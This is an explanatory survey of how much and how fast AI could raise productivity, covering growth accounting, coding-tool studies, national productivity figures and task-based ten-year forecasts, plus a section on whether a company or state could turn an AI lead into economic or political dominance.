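# How much and how fast AI could raise productivity, and whether a small actor could come to dominate

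## Productivity, growth rates and the meaning of dominance

People expect artificial intelligence (AI), like electricity and the computer before it, to raise productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from the labour and equipment it uses. Economists disagree widely about how large the effect will be and how soon it will come. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to a world economy that doubles within a year or less. People also disagree about whether the gains would spread across many firms and countries, or whether a single company, state or alliance might turn an early lead into lasting control.

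### Output per hour

If a bakery's five workers put in 200 hours a week and bake 4,000 loaves, its labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is 20 loaves. If the owner buys more ovens and the same five people bake 4,400 loaves in the same 200 hours, labour productivity rises by 10%, to 22 loaves an hour. This gain comes from capital deepening, which means that each worker has more equipment. If the owner instead keeps the old ovens but reschedules the baking so that they never stand empty, and output again reaches 4,400 loaves, the gain comes from neither extra hours nor extra equipment. Economists assign it to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

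To tell the two cases apart, a statistician has to know how much bread the new ovens ought to have added. The concepts page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* sets out the standard method, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow. It weights the growth of each input by that input's share of the value of output, and it treats whatever growth remains as TFP. If capital earns a third of the bakery's income and the owner has bought 30% more of it, the ovens account for about 10% more bread. That is the whole gain, so TFP has not moved. The bureau also adjusts for the skills and experience of the workforce, and a bakery that swaps apprentices for master bakers gets no credit in TFP for doing so. As a rule:

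growth of labour productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth of workforce skill)

Software counts as capital in these accounts, alongside machines and buildings, so part of AI's contribution will show up as capital deepening, which a forecast of TFP alone leaves out. TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. Because it is a residual, it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale, and its calculation assumes competitive markets.

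Higher productivity does not always mean more output. If new ordering software lets the bakery produce its original 4,000 loaves in 160 hours, labour productivity rises by 25%, but the town has no more bread than before. Total output grows only if the 40 freed hours are used to make something else.

US output per hour in private business outside farming grew by an average of 2.2% a year from 1948 to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Contributions to labor productivity growth*. TFP growth accounted for 1.1 percentage points of that, extra capital per hour for 0.9 and a more skilled workforce for 0.2. Growth in output per hour averaged 1.7% a year from 1981 to 1997, rose to 3.3% from 1997 to 2005 as computers and the internet spread through workplaces, and then fell to 1.4% from 2005 to 2018.

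### Levels, rates and compounding

If growth goes from 2% a year to 3%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 50%. The same forecast can sound negligible or dramatic depending on which measure a writer uses.

Small differences in annual growth rates add up because growth compounds. An economy of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches about 122 after ten years. An extra 0.07 percentage points a year would make it about 0.7% larger than that, a difference that statisticians would struggle to detect. An extra 1.3 points a year would bring it to about 138, or roughly 14% above the baseline. That is a large gain, but it has a precedent in the eight-year surge that began in 1997, which left American output per hour about 13% higher than the pace of the preceding period would have.

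The more radical forecasts require a different measure, the time output takes to double. If output grows at a steady annual rate g, written as a decimal, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Each row assumes exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate. Some models of AI instead predict superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

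A one-off rise in the level of output looks exactly like faster growth while it is under way. If a new tool eventually makes an economy 10% more productive and firms take five years to adopt it, annual growth is about 1.9 percentage points higher for those five years, then returns to its previous rate. The economy stays 10% richer than it would have been without the tool.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and code, with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces installed it, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had one. The electric dynamo did more because it prompted a long run of further inventions, including factories laid out around separate electric motors instead of a central system of belts. They describe the dynamo's effect as a series of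 overlapping light-bulb effects. The compound microscope improved research itself and so made later discoveries easier, which can raise growth for longer still. Baily and colleagues find features of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, based on indicators such as patents, company earnings calls and case studies of four industries. This evidence helps identify the type of technology, but it can't show how large the productivity gain will be. They also stress that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

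### The 2% benchmark

US income per person has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), an essay by a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. Any claim that AI will speed up growth has to be weighed against this record. Income per person differs from output per hour, because people can work more or fewer hours, and from total output, which also rises with population. At 2% a year, income per person doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold over 150 years.

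Electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period. Baily and colleagues list several of these as general-purpose technologies, their term for inventions like the dynamo. None of the five visibly changed the long-run trend, so a technology can evidently be general-purpose and transform daily life without lifting growth above 2%.

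One explanation is that the great inventions kept growth from falling. Jones includes this possibility, labelled "business as usual", in slides that accompany the essay. In that case, AI may be the latest big idea that keeps the economy growing at the same pace for a while longer. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) argues that part of US growth since the 1950s came from rising education and a rising share of resources devoted to research, neither of which can rise forever. If so, growth without AI might well slow from 2%, and AI could be worth a great deal without raising the published rate.

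Despite the historical record, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the growth rate, and he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, draws on the same arguments with a more cautious emphasis in his blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). He concludes that the effect on total growth will probably look modest for up to two decades. The two positions are compatible because Jones's concerns the eventual size of the change and Taylor's concerns its timing. The historical record is better evidence about timing than about size, because none of the earlier technologies could do the whole range of human work. A machine that could would fall outside the experience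 from which the 2% figure comes.

### Substitutes and complements

A spectacular technology can have a modest effect because of how tasks fit together. Two tasks or inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. A bakery can use gas or electric ovens, and will switch to electric ones if they become very cheap. Tasks or inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, like mixing dough and baking it. A bakery that mixes dough a thousand times faster will not produce a thousand times more bread if its ovens stay the same.

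Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm shifts its mix of two inputs towards the cheaper one when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of mixing falls by 10% relative to baking. With an elasticity of 2, the bakery uses about 20% more mixing relative to baking, and mixing's share of its spending grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 5% more, and that share shrinks. When the elasticity is below one, an input that becomes more abundant makes up a smaller share of the economy, and the scarce input limits output.

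Computing has followed the second pattern. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but, as Jones remarks, nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices (a routine operation in scientific computing) very quickly, but a person still decides which ones are worth inverting. In Jones's chart, the share of national income that goes to computers has stayed at a few percent, because falling prices have offset the enormous growth in use.

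Jones uses the term "weak link" for a task that other tasks cannot replace. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold stiffened its rubber seals. Slow progress on a weak link limits total output however fast everything else improves. The same logic applies within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are more radiologists today and they earn more, which Jones attributes to their other tasks. He expects the opposite for drivers if AI takes over all of their tasks, because no human part of the job would be left to gain value.

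How much AI raises output depends heavily on which tasks it does not automate and how much the rest of the economy needs them. It is still unknown whether or when those tasks will also be automated, and optimists and sceptics disagree about it.

### What it would mean to dominate

The same growth figures matter for power, because an actor that grows faster than everyone else takes a rising share of the total. But the word "dominance" covers very different situations.

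A company dominates a market when its customers have no comparable supplier to turn to. This requires a lead over direct competitors, but it does not require unusual growth in the wider economy. No company appears to dominate the market for AI models at present. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report frequent turnover among the leading models and no single model ahead across all uses (abstract in Taylor, 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many competing models, and its customers may switch more readily than most.

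Dominance of world output is a far higher bar. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* defines it as producing more than half of world output, on the grounds that a country above that line could stop trading with the others and still outgrow them. A country that starts with a quarter of world output would have to triple in size relative to the rest of the world to get there. If the rest of the world grows by 2% a year, a country growing one percentage point faster would need more than a century, and a country growing ten points faster would need about twelve years.

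Political and military dominance means the ability to impose decisions on others whether or not they agree. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called its extreme form a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other respects sufficient to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Whether a lead is sufficient depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that being able to destroy the world is not enough to rule it.

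An actor can have economic power without military power, or the reverse, as participants argued in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's session on Bostrom's chapter. One objected that a project would not need half of world output to prevail, since overpowering the major armies would be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He thought a state was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start taking the world's resources unpunished. If he is right, a company could win a very large share of output but keep it only as long as some government allowed it.

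The size of the actor also matters. A small actor here means a company or project whose budget is a tiny fraction of world output, as opposed to a large country or a bloc of countries. When the reading group discussed whether the United States could have used its early monopoly on atomic weapons to rule the world, KatjaGrace found that plausible for the country but hard to imagine for any small group inside the project. In a world economy of more than $100 trillion, a project with $1 billion a year would need about seventeen doublings to match everyone else's output, even if that output did not grow.

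To amount to dominance, a lead also has to last. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a temporary head start, which rivals erode by investing and imitating, from a lead that reinforces itself. In the second case, better AI is used more widely, which generates data and income that help improve the AI further, until the follower can no longer catch up. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage. His model compares two economies, so it applies much more directly to blocs than to a start-up.

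The dispute is about how large the productivity gain will be, how fast it will arrive and how much of it one actor can keep. A huge gain that rivals copied within months would make the world richer but leave its ranking much as before. A smaller gain might change the balance of power if its owner could keep it to itself for decades. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of the technology would therefore leave much of the disagreement about the size and speed of the gain unresolved.

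## Measured gains for workers, firms and national economies

Researchers have measured large productivity gains from AI on single tasks, and smaller ones in finished products and whole firms. In national statistics they have found hints of a gain, but no rise they can confidently attribute to AI. Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming, because programmers took up AI tools early and their work leaves an electronic record at every stage. Programming is probably one of the occupations where current AI helps most, so other work may well gain less.

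### Gains on single tasks

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most published estimates of AI's effect on individual tasks at 15% to 50%. The studies behind that range mainly tested early chatbots and autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a programmer types. In two well-known examples, both about office work, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and Noy and Zhang ran an experiment on professional writing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that less experienced workers gained most in both settings. The most skilled workers may gain a little speed and lose a little quality, according to an OECD review of the evidence (2026).

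For programming, the best evidence from that period is a set of three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the trials, which covered 4,867 developers, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Developers with access to an autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced again gained more. Random assignment matters because productive people tend to pick up new tools first. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used any AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect.

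METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, got the opposite result in a randomised trial in 2025, which Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, so their output per hour fell by about 16%, but they believed AI had made them 20% faster. If experts can misjudge their own speed this badly, surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them deserve little weight.

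METR's result covers only a few experts working on mature code with the tools of early 2025. Those tools are now old, and Demirer and colleagues find that each new generation has had a larger effect on coding activity. The age of the code also seems to matter. At one company, He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in newer code collections and by 12% in those dating from before 2022, though the 12% rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the whole explanation.

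Novices may not always gain the most. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-generated code in more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. A paper by He and colleagues cites this research for the finding that experienced developers received most of the gains. One possible explanation for the difference from the trials is that novices benefit more from a suggested line of code, but it takes an expert to judge whether a long piece of AI-written code is good.

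### One company over 28 months

Short trials can't show what happens once people have learned to use the tools and their employer has reorganised around them. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, bundles of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. During the study, the AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that users regarded as a large step forward in coding.

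Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that rise is due to AI, since other things at the company changed over the same months. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. They took the change in each developer's output after that developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same.

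Their preferred estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as an immediate jump when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with further use. The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Averaged over all the months after adoption, it is 42% in the simplest model and 22% in one that removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant by the usual standard. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The company's activity did double, but AI's share of that increase remains uncertain.

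When managers set a numerical target, staff may meet it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These results don't show how useful the added code was to customers, and counts of pull requests leave out the cost of the tools. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

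He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI and much of its code was new. Results elsewhere are lower. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Some of that increase may reflect busy weeks, when people both write more code and use AI more. They also cite a public-sector study that found no significant change.

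### Where the gain shrinks

A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to the release of finished software. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They identified when each person began to use AI from Microsoft's internal records and visible traces on the site. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier and compared the two over the following months.

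The data cover autocomplete, agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
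| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and they confirmed that adopters and their matches had followed similar paths before adoption. Errors in the matching could still make all the estimates in the column too high or too low, but they would not easily explain why the effect shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product.

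Some of the gain is lost in code review, because a colleague has to read new code before it joins the product. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author.

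The company coped mostly by automating more of its code review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. If such damage exists, part of the productivity gain will be lost later.

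AI-written code also gets less review outside this company, although the pattern is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with visible signs of AI. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a minority of very heavy users probably accounts for it.

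After review, someone has to combine the pieces, settle what the product should do, test it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. That is far below one, so code and the human work that follows it are strong complements. A standard formula shows what this implies. If A is the amount of code, H is the human effort that turns it into a product, and both start at 1 with equal weight, then

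finished output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If people's effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, and the estimated model has several such stages in a row, but output has a ceiling regardless of those details. Once code is plentiful, further progress in writing it adds very little output unless AI also takes over more of the later stages. Newer agents have begun to do so, which has raised the effect on releases from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all the tools together.

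Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces and found a sharp acceleration in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional applications are poor or people need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where demand is less of a problem because the company already knows what it needs.

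*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) likewise reports more new software packages and more GitHub activity since coding agents arrived, but no proof that the amount of usable software has grown. Research cited by Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in books, with AI tripling the number of new titles on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

Reorganisation also takes time. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. It rose as each developer gained experience with the tools. After three months of use it was about one and a half times the earlier level, and after nine months it was about twice the earlier level. Meanwhile, the company rebuilt its review process around automated checks. A trial lasting a few weeks would have captured little more than the first 12%.

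### Whole firms and industries

Outside software, researchers can seldom measure the stages of production in such detail, so they compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Aldasoro and colleagues, as summarised by the OECD, analysed survey data on 12,000 firms in 27 EU countries and found that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4% in the short run. This is compatible with the much larger gains of 15% to 50% in the task studies. For example, if AI raises output per hour by 25% on tasks that take up a fifth of a firm's working time, the firm needs about 4% fewer hours overall for the same output.

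A gain for one firm may also be partly a loss for another. If an advertising agency uses AI to win its rivals' clients, its sales per hour will rise, while those of its rivals, with the same staff and fewer clients, will fall. Studies of whole industries largely avoid this problem because they count winners and losers together. Using data from 31 countries, Bick and colleagues, also in the OECD's review, found that labour productivity in Europe and the United States grew faster between 2022 and 2024 in industries where more firms had adopted AI. Çakır Melek and Miller found a similar link within American industries since 2022, but not yet across a broad range of them.

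These are correlations. Firms in fast-growing industries have more money to spend on new tools, and the information industry was quick to adopt both earlier software and AI. The extent of adoption is also uncertain. The OECD cites an estimate that firms employing about 78% of American workers were using AI by November 2025, but warns that other surveys produce different results because they define AI differently. A firm counts as a user whether its staff rely on AI all day or one department tries it once a month.

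If firms with half of a country's workers raised their productivity by 4% over four years, and no one else lost anything, national output per hour would grow by an extra 0.5 percentage points a year. That would matter over a decade, but ordinary fluctuations could hide it for several years.

### What the national figures show

US output per hour in private business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, The Tribune (2026) reported from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary release of 5 November. It grew by 2.1% over the four quarters to that point, the figure in the headline of the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year, so 3.6% corresponds to growth of only about 0.9% in the quarter. An error of a quarter of a percent in measured output would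 therefore change the annual rate by a percentage point.

Recent estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show how much the quarterly rate changes. Successive editions of its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) give the figures for 2025 and for the second quarter of 2026, and CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives the revised figure for the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | First estimate, annual rate | Later estimate | Growth over four quarters, first estimate |
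|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8% | – | 2.8% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6% | – | 2.1% |

In this table, quarterly growth at an annual rate ranges from 1.4% to 5.2%, while growth over four quarters ranges only from 1.9% to 2.8%. Someone could therefore pick a single quarter to argue either that there is an AI boom or that there isn't.

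The latest quarter's productivity estimate is likely to change again because it predates a revision to economic growth. On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures US output, raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (Rio Times, 2026) says investment was revised up mainly because of new figures for software prices. If the extra output carries over to the productivity estimate and hours stay the same, the quarter's productivity growth would rise from 3.6% to about 4.5% or a little more, but growth over four quarters would rise only from 2.1% to about 2.3%. Much of the increase would come from a new estimate of how fast software prices are changing, not from newly discovered goods or services.

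Measurement methods can affect estimates of productivity growth even over decades. The UK's Office for National Statistics has changed how it estimates hours of work, as News Anyway describes in *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026). The change did not affect output estimates, but it raised estimated productivity growth for 1997 to 2024 from an average of 1.1% a year to 1.3%. This difference of 0.2 percentage points is larger than the entire effect of AI in the most cautious forecasts.

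Longer comparisons are more informative than single quarters. US output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That improves on a weak period but only matches the 1948 to 2018 average. Part of the improvement also came too early for AI to have caused it, because the 2.2% average starts from the end of 2019, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group, while firms' use of AI was rising sharply.

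### Equipment, the business cycle and TFP

Even a lasting rise in output per hour would not show that AI had made workers more efficient, because companies are also buying a lot of equipment. American business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace in six years, according to Khaleej Times (*US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026), which links the upgraded investment figures mostly to AI. When this equipment goes into use, it raises labour productivity through capital deepening, even if total factor productivity does not change.

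This capital deepening is a real effect of AI, but unlike a gain in TFP, it requires the country to give up other spending to pay for the machines, and its contribution to growth fades when investment levels off. That contribution also depends on the total stock of machines, which grows far more slowly than yearly purchases do. The OECD thinks capital deepening may explain part of recent American growth. It also reports that growth in TFP, which it calls multifactor productivity, was still weak across its member countries in 2024. TFP grew fastest in information and communication services and in professional services such as law and consulting, where AI is already common. This is consistent with an early effect of AI, although one year's figures aren't enough to establish it.

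The business cycle can also raise productivity for a while. When demand grows faster than firms can or will hire, existing staff produce more per hour. The United States added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2.0 million in 2024, while its economy continued to grow. Economists cited in The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) said that trade and immigration policy had reduced the demand for workers and their supply, and that heavy spending on AI had made firms unsure how many people they would need. On that account, AI was affecting productivity partly by making employers cautious about hiring, before it had replaced anyone's work. The OECD lists other possible causes, including the spread of digital working during the Covid-19 pandemic, growing trade in services and the end of a period in which firms had kept more staff than they needed.

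Workers have received only part of the recent gain. Hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as much as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### Delayed gains and the J-curve

Electricity and computers both took decades to affect productivity on a large scale. Power companies began to sell current in the 1880s, but American factories did not see the main benefit until the 1920s. The larger gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants around separate motors.

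Computers followed a similar course. Businesses were buying them in large numbers by the 1970s, yet in 1987 Robert Solow remarked that they were still absent from the productivity statistics. American productivity began to surge only in the late 1990s. Research on the period found that computers raised productivity when firms also reorganised work, trained their staff and let more people make decisions.

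Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson give a reason why productivity might even appear to fall at first. They call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because on a chart it would dip and then climb like the letter J. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and internal software. Official accounts record these investments poorly, so statisticians count the hours spent on them but miss much of what those hours produce.

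Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce output worth $100,000. For a year, they spend 50 of those hours learning an AI system and rewriting procedures. Recorded output falls to $95,000 and recorded productivity falls by 5%, although the staff are as productive as before and have created something of lasting value. The next year they return to normal work, and the new procedures raise output to $108,000. Recorded productivity rises by almost 14%, but the actual improvement is 8%, and some of that is a return on the earlier investment. Across a whole economy, measured productivity growth is too low while this unrecorded investment is rising quickly, and too high later, when the investment levels off and its benefits arrive.

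The J-curve is plausible, but people can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure. Flat productivity could mean firms are investing in a transformation or the technology isn't very useful, and the national total looks the same either way. Recent American data show no obvious dip, since output per hour has been growing faster than in the 2010s. Defenders of the J-curve have to argue that growth would have been even faster if the statistics had counted everything. To test that claim, researchers need direct measures of what firms spend on training and reorganisation. New international accounting rules, agreed in 2025, cover more of this spending and give more attention to data, software and AI, but the OECD doesn't expect figures for enough countries before the early 2030s.

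The delays seen with earlier technologies are a poor guide to how long AI will take. Software spreads faster than factory buildings, and most office workers already have the computers they need to use AI. But firms still have to redesign jobs and change rules and habits. Even the company that He and colleagues studied, whose leaders were enthusiastic and set no limit on spending on tools, needed ten months to double one measure of activity. Hospitals, courts and building firms have more people to persuade, and their mistakes can do more harm.

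### Linking a rise to AI

Economists could credit AI with a rise in national productivity if the rise lasted through both a slowdown and a boom, and if it spread across industries and countries as AI use did. They would also need to subtract the contribution of extra equipment or count it separately. The industry studies by Bick and colleagues and by Çakır Melek and Miller are a start, but they would be more convincing if those industries had not already been ahead before 2022, and if output rose most where firms had used AI longest, as it did among the developers in He and colleagues' study.

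Comparisons between countries show how hard it is to isolate AI's effect on productivity. US labour productivity across the whole economy grew by 2.2% in 2024, more than double its average in the 2010s, while the European Union's grew by 0.2%, far below its earlier average of 1.2%. That gap was consistent with an AI effect, since American firms were adopting AI so quickly, but it narrowed from 2 percentage points to 0.3 in 2025, when the OECD's preliminary figures put American growth at 1.7% and European growth at 1.4%. Europe almost certainly did not close most of its gap in AI within a year, so energy prices, trade and demand must explain much of the 2024 difference. A few more years of data should show whether the American lead widens again, and whether it is largest in the industries that use AI most.

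## Ten-year forecasts built up from tasks

Economists can't yet isolate AI's effect in national statistics, so they have tried to estimate it from individual tasks. They work out which tasks AI can help with, how much it saves on each and how much of the economy those tasks make up, then add up the savings over about ten years. Their central estimates for the United States range from less than 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of extra TFP growth a year. Nearly all of them use the same formula, so they disagree mainly about the inputs.

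### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes in an efficient economy:

percentage gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

If mixing dough accounts for 5% of a bakery's costs and a better mixer cuts that cost by 10%, the bakery can make the same bread for 0.5% less. Small rearrangements, such as moving some staff to another step to take advantage of the cheaper mixing, add almost nothing if the bakery already uses its resources well, so the theorem leaves them out. An economist can therefore work out what a small improvement in a task is worth from that task's share of costs, without knowing how the tasks fit together.

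The result is a gain in TFP, which implies a larger gain in labour productivity. When TFP rises, new equipment becomes more profitable, and firms buy more of it until capital has grown in line with output. Labour productivity then rises by roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 60%, a TFP gain of 0.6 percentage points a year corresponds to a labour productivity gain of 1 point. Comparing one author's TFP figure with another's labour productivity figure would therefore make their forecasts seem to disagree when they may not.

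### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He multiplies four numbers to get it.

He takes the first from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in each American occupation by how much of the work a large language model (an AI system trained on text) could do. On his reading of the ratings, tasks worth 19.9% of GDP are exposed to AI. Using AI won't be profitable for all of them, because installing and adapting a system costs money. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that computer vision, which interprets images, would pay for itself in 23% of the tasks it could do, and Acemoglu applies that share to AI in general. This leaves tasks worth about 4.6% of GDP.

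For these tasks he assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average of a 14% gain in customer support and a 40% gain in professional writing. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

TFP is therefore about 0.7% higher after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The abstract of the first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71%. A few months later, in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu put the average saving at about 14% and the total TFP gain at 0.66%. He thinks even this is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to a little over 0.5%.

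### Changing the inputs

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model research group, uses the same task ratings and finds twice as much exposure. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands, according to whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99% or all of it. They also published a simplified scale that scores the bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, and so left out the middle band. Arnon includes that band and counts each task in it as 70% exposed, the midpoint of its range, which raises the exposed share of GDP from 20% to 40%. Arnon's reading is closer to the original definitions, so Acemoglu's figure for this input looks too low.

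Arnon keeps the 23% share of tasks worth automating and assumes a labour saving of 25%, growing to 40% over the coming decades. He spreads the gain over time based on how quickly workplaces took up personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. In his forecast, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new places to use it. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI. Almost all of this gain raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

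The 25% saving rests on uneven evidence. One of the seven studies behind it found that job applicants who got software help with their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired. That isn't a cost saving, and the applicants may have taken jobs that others would have got.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) keeps Acemoglu's labour share and changes the other three inputs. The table shows how each change alone would affect his 0.7% forecast.

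| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
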